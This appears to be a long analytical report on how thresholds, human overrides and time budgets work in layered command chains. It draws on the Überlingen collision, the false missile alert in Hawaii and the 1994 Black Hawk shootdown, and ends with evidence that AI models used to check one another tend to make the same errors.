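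Real attacks are scarce, so developers may train and check a model on data in which half the examples are hostile. A calibrated score of 0.99 on such data corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. If only 10 in 10,000 tracks are hostile in operation, the odds that a track with this score is a threat are 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9 per cent. The score would have to be about 0.99999 for that probability to reach 99 per cent.

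By the formula, 0.99 is still almost exactly the right threshold if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The danger is that an officer in the next layer who sees "99 per cent hostile" on a screen will reasonably conclude that little checking is needed, and the chain will begin to behave like the trusting one in the three-layer example. If the display adjusted the score for the current base rate and showed 9 per cent, the officer would have reason to check the same track again.

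The base-rate correction works only if hostile and harmless tracks in the field resemble those in the training data, even if their proportions differ. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research quoted by Brookings, argued that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and verify a system. A model can then give a high score to something unlike anything it was trained on, and adjusting for the base rate won't correct the error. Two models trained on similar data may also make the same mistake, in which case their agreement adds little evidence beyond one model's score.

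A score, used carefully, could still improve on a plain yes or no. Tsitsiklis pointed out that if sensors sent their likelihoods instead of short verdicts, the fusion centre would have all the information it needed to make the best possible decision, as long as the sensors' errors were independent. A headquarters could then treat a likelihood ratio of 12 from one battery differently from a ratio of 4,000 from another, which it couldn't do if both batteries only reported "hostile".

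## Deciding who can stop an action, how fast, and what silence means

A headquarters that learns how weak a battery's evidence is may want to stop the engagement. Whether it can depends on what kind of override it has, how long the override takes to use, and what the weapon does until someone answers.

### Four kinds of override

With *prior consent*, the machine does not act until a person approves. With a *veto*, the machine shows what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. An *abort* stops an action that has already begun, such as an interceptor's flight. A *stand-down*, such as a cease-fire order to every battery in a region, stops a whole class of actions at once.

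*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without operator input. Consent is the fifth step and veto the sixth. If the operator does nothing, a system that requires consent will not act, but one that allows only a veto will go ahead. An attentive operator may hardly notice the difference, since both involve looking at a symbol and pressing a button.

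The Patriot missile system has had four ways to stop an engagement. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator consents. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator vetoes the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile after launch. The order to put launchers on standby was an example of the fourth way, a stand-down.

| Override | Nobody present or reachable | Person present but unsure | When this default makes sense |
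|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Nothing happens | Nothing happens until the person decides | The action is irreversible and the defenders can survive a delay |
| Veto | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead when time runs out | The threat is too fast for approval, or would cut off whoever approves |
| Abort | The action runs to its end | The same, with less time left each second | The start cannot wait, but the harm comes later |
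| Stand-down | Existing orders stay in force | The same | One error suggests that others will follow |

People who are unsure often wait, so doubtful cases usually end in the default. A designer who chooses a veto is therefore also deciding that the weapon should fire in those cases.

The threshold formula gives a starting point for choosing the default. If nobody answers, the evidence about the track is usually unchanged, so the default should be whatever that evidence justifies. Silence can itself be evidence of an attack, because an attack may destroy the headquarters. Suppose a headquarters is out of contact 2 per cent of the time on ordinary days and 50 per cent of the time during an attack. Its silence then has a likelihood ratio of 25. If the odds against a track being hostile start at 999 to 1, silence lowers them only to about 40 to 1, which is weak justification for firing. For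 the battery that shot down the Tornado, silence was even weaker evidence, because its communications equipment had not arrived.

The opposite default, holding fire until someone approves, also has risks. According to Hawley, after the F/A-18 shootdown the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that. In his view, the change took Patriot out of the fight and did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles.

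An abort can look more useful after an accident than it was at the time. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not ending the engagement after launch, because it judged that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this hindsight bias. The director had not meant to launch anything, so he first had to realise that a missile was in the air. A stand-down also helps only if someone orders it. In the *Gettysburg* shootdown over the Red Sea in December 2024, five minutes passed without a cease-fire order.

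When time allows, a designer can make silence less ambiguous by giving the reviewer a third button to signal that they have seen the track and are still deciding. Without it, the battery receives no signal from either an officer who is still thinking or one who has left the room.

### Drawing up a time budget

A time budget shows whether anyone can use an override in time. The available time runs from when the first evidence reaches a sensor to the last moment when an order would still take effect, which may be well before the harm itself. The analyst adds up the time needed for detection, display, comprehension, consultation and execution, and compares the total with the time available.

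In this invented example, a battery in automatic mode launches 30 seconds after its radar first detects a threatening object. The operator can veto the launch and, under the rules, so can headquarters.

| Step | Operator's veto (seconds) | Headquarters' veto (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the object and the computer classifies it | 6 | 6 |
| Track appears and the operator notices it | 5 | 5 |
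| Operator works out what it may be | 12 | 12 |
| Operator reaches headquarters and explains | – | 20 |
| Headquarters decides and replies | – | 10 |
| Operator presses the button and the system responds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **26** | **56** |

The headquarters' veto cannot prevent the launch, because it takes effect 26 seconds afterward. It is also too late to abort the interceptor in flight. If the interceptor flies for 15 seconds, the deadline moves to 45 seconds, and the veto still takes effect 11 seconds after that.

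On average, the operator can veto the action with four seconds to spare. But if the total time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six seconds, the veto will come too late about a quarter of the time. An abort allows another 15 seconds, so the operator would be too late less than once in a thousand attempts, provided that an abort is as quick to use as the veto. A time budget should therefore include slow times as well as typical ones, measured with crews at the end of a shift who have several tracks on the screen.

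If the total is too long, the designers can give the decision to someone closer or shorten a step. They can also move the decision earlier, for example by having headquarters mark out the areas where a battery may not fire automatically. If none of this works, they should delete the veto from the diagram of the control structure, so that nobody counts it as a safeguard.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

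In one well-documented air traffic control case, an override came too late and then conflicted with another. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau.

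A centre in Zurich was controlling both aircraft, which were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, as night-shift controllers had done for years with the management's knowledge. The other was working at two adjacent workstations on two radio frequencies.

Meanwhile, technicians were changing the radar system, which was running in a reduced mode. The main telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off, and the backup line had a fault. The controller did not know that the visual conflict alert was also off. It would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controllers had not read the written instructions for the work, which did not explain these effects anyway. A delayed Airbus then needed guidance to the airport at Friedrichshafen, and the controller spent much of the last few minutes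 before the collision trying to telephone the airport.

Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control on the ground. It first announces nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to telephone Zurich and cannot get through |
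| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which an order to descend would have kept the prescribed separation |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on a TCAS instruction |
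| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The second line comes from a time budget. The aircraft came closer than the permitted seven nautical miles at 21:34:56. By then the Tupolev should have been 1,000 feet lower, which takes a minute at the normal rate of descent. That leaves about seven seconds for giving the order. The actual order came a minute too late. Even with a working telephone, the controller in Karlsruhe would have had only 25 seconds to get an answer, explain the problem and have Zurich pass on an order in time to preserve the full separation. (A later warning could still have prevented the collision.)

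Even with the order coming late, either it or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. Together they sent both aircraft down. The aircraft met 1,110 feet below their original height, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, the two aircraft would also have missed each other.

The Tupolev's crew had begun to descend on the controller's instruction when TCAS instructed them to climb. The co-pilot, who had no official duties on this flight, said "It says 'climb'", and the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The BFU could not establish the pilot's reasons but thought his decision understandable from his point of view. The controller had spoken first and urgently, and had mentioned the other aircraft, which suggested that he was managing the conflict. The pilot may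 also not have known that TCAS normally gives the other crew the opposite instruction.

His manuals did not make clear whether to follow TCAS or air traffic control. One paragraph prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, but another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as a help when there was no contact with the ground. The crew had attended a course on TCAS but had never practised using it in a simulator.

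The controller could not see the TCAS advisories either crew had received and depended on the crews to report them by radio. The Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls, and the frequency was busy, so 23 seconds passed before his crew reported the descent. The controller did not hear the report. Part of it was unintelligible, and the Airbus was calling him at the other workstation. He had already turned his attention away from the two aircraft because he believed the conflict was solved.

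BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS instructions regardless of what a controller says before, during or after them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. TCAS should take priority here because it coordinates both aircraft, while the controller had spoken to only one. BFU also wanted TCAS instructions to appear automatically on controllers' screens. Both changes are needed, since a controller who cannot see a TCAS instruction may keep giving orders that contradict it.

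### The person at the screen

The Zurich controller was overloaded, but missile crews more often have too little to do. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley argued that sustained attention is hard and stressful, and that people do it badly when nothing happens for hours. An operator who only supervises a machine also loses touch with the situation, because the job doesn't require minute-to-minute judgments. The skills needed to take control decay over months. In an emergency, the operator has to work out what is going on before deciding whether to intervene, which lengthens the comprehension step in the time budget just when it needs to be short.

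Automation bias makes this worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. It traces the bias to the user's experience, the machine's design and the organisation's habits. It illustrates the role of organisational habits by comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The Army tended to trust the system and the Navy tended to trust the person, although a Navy crew under stress could err by rejecting correct data.

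Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. If the crew approves every recommendation, including false ones, a battery in semi-automatic mode fires at the same targets as it would in automatic mode, only a few seconds later. The official requirement for "positive human control" did little to prevent this, because in practice it could mean little more than having somebody in the chair.

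Hawley's conclusion comes from long observation, not a controlled comparison of crews, but replaying past false alarms to a particular crew would test it. If the crew stops none of them, requiring its consent delays action without adding protection.

Hawley blamed the Army for cutting training time and crew experience after 1991. The Army had also taught rote drills, which prepare a crew only for the situations in the manual. After 2003 it taught trainees to question the system's classifications and gave them cases like the shootdowns. But it did not lengthen the courses much, and similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley was also no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job, which suggests that training may not be able to prepare people for some supervisory roles.

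### Experiments on reviewing AI recommendations

Recent experiments show more precisely when a human check helps. In the largest, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, in which they had planted four errors.

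Participants were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent if they had accepted every suggestion, so their review helped a good deal. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the rules. For a missile crew, a wrong-cell error is like a misread altitude, which the crew could check against another display. Mistaking a Tornado for a missile because it meets the computer's criteria is closer to an error that requires an understanding of the rules.

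Half the participants, chosen at random, had to supply the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections than the others but also overturned fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy was higher, at 68 per cent against 66. This difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for participants' characteristics. A bonus for the most accurate tenth, also assigned at random, made no clear difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

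Review was bound to look useful in a test where more than half the suggestions were wrong. Suppose reviewers catch two-thirds of a machine's errors and wrongly overturn 10 per cent of its correct answers. They reduce total mistakes only if the machine is wrong more than about 13 per cent of the time. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they correct about seven errors in 1,000 cases and introduce 99. That may still be worthwhile if a wrong shot is far worse than a missed one, but a machine that is usually right needs reviewers who seldom overrule it without good reason.

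Military training may help with that. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

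The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases and the public in 11.6 per cent. The study's summary tables give higher figures, 14 and 23 per cent, with a similar ratio. The cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group. In the easier rounds, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials.

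Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education, which includes courses on AI, made their trust better calibrated. The cadets' skill at the task is at least as plausible an explanation. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. If so, training crews to recognise aircraft may protect them more than warning them about automation bias would. The cadets also had not sat through a long, quiet watch before the test.

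Other studies suggest that competence in the task matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that found no bias, experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. The studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence of it. This is more encouraging for radiologists, who see real cases every day, than for missile crews, who may never see a real attack in their careers.

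The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias toward over-reliance persists with newer tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Design can reduce it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Deciding first takes time, though, and a crew with 30 seconds may not have enough, even if a headquarters with several minutes does.

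### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The agency's staff knew within a minute or two that the alert was false, but took 38 minutes to correct it through the same channels.

*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) reports the state's own inquiry, and *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting. Both describe an unannounced drill at the change of shift. The outgoing supervisor meant to test the incoming crew, but the incoming supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing crew and was not there to oversee it. The drill opened with a recorded call that imitated US Pacific Command. The call began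 and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but by mistake it also contained the sentence "This is not a drill."

The officer at the alert terminal opened a menu that listed test and live alerts together and chose the live one. The software displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes", and no second person had to agree.

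Why he did so is uncertain. He stated that he had heard only "This is not a drill" and believed the attack was real, but everyone else in the room had heard the word "exercise". Oliveira reported that colleagues had been uneasy about him for over ten years and that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. Wiley could not judge his account because the man who gave it refused to speak to the FCC. Under either explanation, one mistaken person could alert the whole state, a weakness that the 26 successful practice runs before that day had not exposed.

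The timings below follow Wiley's account.

| Stage | Time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| From the practice call to the live alert | 8:05–8:07 | 2 |
| From the alert to its cancellation | 8:07–8:12 | 5 |
| Until staff discussed a correction over the alert system | 8:12–8:27 | 15 |
| Choosing a type of message and consulting federal officials | 8:27–8:31 | 4 |
| Preparing and sending the correction | 8:31–8:45 | 14 |

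The cancellation only prevented the system from sending the alert again, for example to phones that had been switched off. It did not recall the messages already on people's screens, and it sent no all-clear, so for the public, silence meant that the warning still stood. Staff spent the next quarter of an hour phoning counties and broadcasters, while calls from frightened residents jammed the agency's lines. The agency posted its first correction on social media at 8:20. The governor shared it four minutes later. He could not do so sooner because he did not know his Twitter password.

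Oliveira found that the agency had wrongly believed it must consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) before sending the correction. In its own timeline, the agency wrote that it acted "after getting authorization" from FEMA (Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, 2018). This mistake explains only part of the delay, because officials agreed within 45 seconds once they were on the line. The agency spent most of the 38 minutes working out what to do and preparing a message that nobody had written in advance. None of the 20 steps in its checklist covered a false alert. Agency planners had already noticed the need for an all-clear message, and Oliveira judged that finishing one in the previous two months would have prevented the delay.

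The gap extended beyond Hawaii. Later in 2018, the FCC noted that its rules for state alert plans covered procedures for sending emergency information but specified none for preventing or correcting false alerts.

Hawaii added a prepared correction and began requiring two officers to validate every alert and test. The second officer adds some delay to a real warning, which may be worth accepting after a false one. The prepared correction takes almost no effort to add, but it creates a new risk, because an all-clear sent by mistake during a real attack would bring people out of shelter. Sending the correction should therefore also require a second officer, and the time allowed for it should include finding one.

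## Listing and checking what each layer assumes about the others

Hawaii's second officer adds protection only by reading the alert instead of assuming that the first officer read it properly. Every threshold and override in a command chain depends on beliefs like this about other layers, and most of them aren't written in any manual. An *assumption register* lists these beliefs and, for each one, how someone would find out that it was false.

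### Building the register

The analyst starts from the control structure diagram. For each arrow, the analyst separately asks the people at each end what they think the other end does, then compares their answers with each other and with the logs. If the answers differ, at least one layer is relying on a false assumption. For software, the analyst reads the specification and asks the developers what inputs they expected.

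An entry must be specific enough to be false. Nobody can check "the radar aircraft supports the fighters", but anyone with a recording can check "the radar aircraft tells the fighters about every friendly aircraft within 50 miles". For a Patriot battery in March 2003, an entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A friendly aircraft answers a Mode 4 query |
| Owner | An officer at the air operations centre |
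| Evidence | Poor, since Mode 4 had often failed in exercises |
| What would show that it is false | A scheduled friendly flight does not answer |
| Who would notice | Perhaps nobody, because some power failures gave the pilot no warning and the battery could not see the wider air picture |
| What the chain does if it is false | The computer treats the silence as a sign of a missile, and the crew may fire in self-defence |

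The owner of an entry is the person who has to keep it up to date and act when the assumption fails. That person needs authority over both layers. A battery commander, for example, can't order pilots to test their transponders.

The fifth row matters most when deciding what to fix first, because an assumption that fails without anyone noticing can stay false for years, whereas a crew soon repairs a radio that goes dead. A register that lists everything will go unread, so it should contain only assumptions whose failure would move the chain toward harm or disable an override.

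### Six assumptions that recur

| Assumption | Where it failed | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Another layer has already checked | In Hawaii, the incoming supervisor left the drill to the outgoing one, who was testing the incoming crew | Ask each layer for its own record of the check |
| Two sources are independent | Near Karbala, neighbouring Patriot radars probably shared the interference behind the false track | Trace both reports back to their sensors and count how often they are wrong together |
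| No reply means not friendly | The Tornado's transponder was silent | Measure how often friendly aircraft fail to answer |
| The data are current | The *Vincennes* crew may have asked about a track number that by then belonged to another aircraft | Stop the input and see whether the display changes |
| The equipment works | The Zurich controller did not know that his visual conflict alert was off | Send a test signal along the whole path |
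| There will be time to correct | A headquarters' veto may take 56 seconds when the battery fires after 30 | Time the correction with a real crew |

The assumption about replies is harder to handle than the others because it is partly true. Silence is evidence of a threat, and it is stronger evidence the more reliably friendly aircraft answer. If hostile aircraft never answer, silence has a likelihood ratio of 100 when one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer, and ten when one in ten fails to. A crew that assumes one in 100 when the true rate is one in ten gives silence ten times the weight it deserves, so the register should record the measured rate at which friendly aircraft fail to answer and the date it was measured.

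Crews trust their equipment partly because a broken system can look exactly like a working one with nothing to report, as it did to the crew of the *Gettysburg* in 2024. A test signal helps, provided it can't be mistaken for a real one. NORAD's line tests were mistaken for real signals in 1980.

### The Black Hawk shootdown, 14 April 1994

All six assumptions were present in northern Iraq in 1994. After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters inside the zone, killing all 26 people aboard. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* ranks it as the deadliest friendly fire incident involving US military aircraft since the Cold War. The operation's crews had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident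 over the previous 1,000 days.

An Air Force board investigated the accident, and GAO reviewed and partly corrected the board's findings in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey reconstructed what each party believed, drawing partly on *Friendly Fire* (2000) by Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour.

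The helicopters carried coalition officers and Kurdish representatives from Zakhu, just inside the zone, toward Irbil, much deeper in it. An AWACS radar aircraft over Turkey was supposed to track all the aircraft. One controller on its crew handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. The AWACS also carried the Airborne Command Element, an officer who represented the director of air operations and could stop fighters from engaging. The two F-15s' job was to search the zone before any other aircraft entered.

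The helicopters had entered about an hour before the fighters. When they left Zakhu, their pilots gave the en-route controller a code word for their destination. He did not know which town it meant, did not look it up, and thought they would stay near the border. Their radar and IFF returns faded when they flew into mountains. The computer kept moving their track at its last speed and direction, but without the "H" that marked a helicopter. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the stray symbol. The director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared by itself after 60 seconds. He later testified that the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed, and had removed the symbol to avoid sending commanders on the ground an inaccurate picture.

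Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead F-15 pilot picked up a low, slow contact that did not answer his Mode 1 query. He reported it, and the AWACS replied that it had no contact there. A Mode 4 query brought a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing. He reported again, and this time the en-route controller confirmed a radar return at that spot but did not mention that it might be friendly. The recording shows that the AWACS was receiving friendly IFF replies from the helicopters, at first intermittently and then continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the symbols for the fighters and the helicopters were too close together to read.

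Both pilots then flew past to look. The lead pilot told GAO that he had the helicopters in view for three or four seconds, and the wingman for two or three. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them resemble Iraq's Soviet-built Hind helicopters, which carried weapons in the same place. According to Leveson and colleagues, none of the pictures the pilots had trained with showed these tanks, and Army photographers had taken the helicopter pictures from the ground. The lead pilot reported two Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as confirmation, and each pilot fired one missile.

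The Airborne Command Element had heard the exchange and was considering whether the helicopters were bait in an Iraqi trap. He did not intervene because he thought the pilots had not yet committed themselves, and he "had no idea they were going to react so quickly".

### What the wrong IFF code explains

The helicopters were using the Mode 1 code for flights outside the zone. In the opinion that GAO reprinted, the president of the Air Force board concluded that this was why the F-15s got no Mode 1 reply. A later Air Force analysis found that, with the settings the pilots described, their displays should have shown any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. Nobody has established why the pilots saw none, or why the Mode 4 reply lasted only a moment.

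Maclean (2017), in *Shoot, Don't Shoot*, a training book for the Royal Australian Air Force, calls the pilots' reliance on Mode 1 a key factor that every official inquiry overlooked. Under the operation's rules, Modes 2 and 4 were the main means of identification, but the lead pilot had briefed Modes 1 and 4, and the helicopters were sending the correct Mode 2 code. GAO did record the discrepancy in a footnote, but drew no conclusion from it. Maclean makes a good point about procedure, but it can't fully explain the lack of replies, because a Mode 2 reply should have appeared on at least some of the attempts anyway.

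Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the same code inside the zone and that nobody had ever told them it was wrong, though an investigator looking for a single broken rule would probably choose the code.

### How each unit had moved away from the plan

Each group was following a practice that worked for its own purposes, while somebody else was relying on the original plan.

| Group | Common plan | Local practice | Who was relying on the plan |
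|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter crews | Enter after the fighters' search, then change code and radio frequency | Entered first, and kept the code and frequency used outside | The F-15 pilots, who expected no friendly helicopters |
| AWACS crew | Hand aircraft over to the zone controller at the border | Left helicopters with the en-route controller | The task force commander, who thought the AWACS was watching the helicopters closely |
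| F-15 pilots | Report any unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element | Spoke to the controllers and decided for themselves | The Airborne Command Element, who expected them to ask |
| Flying squadrons | Work from the same daily information | The F-16 squadron obtained helicopter flight times, and the F-15 squadron did not | The task force commander, who thought everyone had them |

Nearly every entry in the third column had a reason behind it. The helicopters went to Zakhu so often that commanders had officially exempted them from waiting for the search, but nobody told the fighter pilots. The task force commander testified that staff had told him the separate radio frequency was a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Switching frequency would not have helped unless the F-15s also turned off the anti-jamming mode. Their orders listed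 the aircraft types that required this but did not include the Black Hawk.

The controllers did not hand over the helicopters because the helicopters usually stayed near the border, and two handovers for a few minutes' flying seemed wasteful. No written procedure covered helicopters either. The F-16 squadron wanted the helicopters' flight times because its pilots sometimes flew low, where they might meet a helicopter, while the F-15s stayed high.

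The commander had made some effort to check. He rode in the helicopters and came away thinking that the AWACS monitored them well. He also flew F-16s, saw helicopter schedules in that squadron's orders and assumed that every squadron received them. Only that squadron did, so the evidence column should record where each piece of evidence came from.

The AWACS should have made up for many of these gaps. According to the board's president, four members of its crew had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near the contacts, and there is no evidence that any of them recognised or responded to it. Two experienced instructors were aboard to help the new crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to read and sleep. Snook's book has a heading for "The Fallacy of Social Redundancy", according to the contents list at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Adding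 a second controller may not add an independent check, because a controller who can see that a colleague is responsible may reasonably look at something else.

### Practical drift

Snook called the wider process *practical drift*, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners first write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. On ordinary days the units hardly depend on one another, so many of the rules seem pointless. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the adapted version as normal practice. When the units later do depend on one another, each follows its own practice but expects the others to follow the original rules.

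Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1997 why organisations move in this direction. He described work as bounded by three limits: the cost at which the organisation fails financially, the workload that staff will not accept, and the point at which accidents begin. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both get results within days, and both push the work toward the third limit, which is hard to see until someone crosses it. Layered safeguards make it even harder to see, since a crew that skips one check usually suffers no harm as long as the other layers work. Whether a shortcut is safe therefore depends on which shortcuts people are taking in the other layers, and usually nobody has a list of them.

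Drift explains the actions of the AWACS crew and the helicopters better than those of the fighter pilots. About a week before the accident, other F-15s had at first ignored an order from an Airborne Command Element, the officer in charge aboard the AWACS, to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. The director of air operations then told the F-15 detachment's representative that this officer had final authority. GAO could not confirm that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at that meeting. Officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots had a discipline problem and an intense rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only kill. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. An Air Force task force attributed the whole accident to only two failures by individual crews: the AWACS crew gave no accurate picture, and the pilots misidentified the target.

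Snook, by contrast, concluded that everyone behaved much as theory would predict. His explanation, drift, accounts for why nobody had told the pilots whose helicopters they might see, and haste accounts for why they took one quick look. If the pilots had taken more time, they might have learned whose helicopters these were, although GAO thought it hard to predict whether a direct call to the Airborne Command Element would have changed the outcome.

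Drift is also not always bad, because local practice often improves on a rule written by someone who had never done the job. An auditor who tries to correct every departure from procedure will waste effort and annoy competent people. A departure becomes dangerous when another layer still relies on the old rule, and the best place to look for such cases is at the boundaries between units. In northern Iraq, the assumption that no friendly aircraft entered before the F-15s was false whenever a helicopter used its exemption. A clerk could have discovered this by comparing the helicopter unit's log with the fighters' schedule, without having to foresee an accident.

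Many of the corrections turned assumptions into checks. Within a day, commanders began adding helicopter flight times to the daily order. They also required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode 4 worked before it entered the zone, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades.

### When one AI model checks another

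A command that uses an AI model to classify tracks may add a second model to check the first. The second helps only to the extent that it is right when the first is wrong. A buyer may assume that models from two companies will err independently. An analyst can test this unusually easily by running both models on cases with known answers and comparing the second model's overall error rate with its error rate on the cases the first got wrong. If the two rates are about equal, the models err independently on the test cases.

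Measurements from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that different models don't err independently. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared how 15 open-weight models from five families judged the same claims. In one analysis, which read the judgments from the models' internal activity, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model errs in 1 per cent of cases, a correlation of 0.26 means that the second model repeats about 27 per cent of the first one's errors, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

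The correlation can be much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

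Adding more models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Models that failed a question mostly chose the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75 per cent of the time would reach about 98 per cent by majority vote.

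Software engineers have long faced this problem in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a vote. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the idea with programs written by language models. Groups of three versions achieved 43 per cent of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. The figure fell below 30 per cent when a single model wrote all the versions. This is still a real benefit, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that correlated failures do not by themselves make redundancy useless.

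A different model is usually a better reviewer than a second session of the same one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), repeated reviews by one model shared 52 to 62 per cent of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 per cent. Giving the same model a different context made no clear difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because overlap can also be lower when one reviewer finds more than the other.

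Some errors can be caught without knowing the right answer, because a model that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* used this test on pairs of models that wrongly agreed. Based on the models' outputs, the test exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false agreements. In the rest, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which no check for contradictions can detect. Choosing models from different families did not eliminate these cases.

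None of these tasks is much like classifying radar tracks, so a command has to measure the correlation using its own models and cases, including odd ones such as a friendly jet descending like a missile. Until then, it should treat agreement between two models as little more evidence than one model's result. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one model is wrong, and a person should then look at the track. Two models that receive the same track also share any fault in it, so checking against another sensor will often help more than adding a third model.

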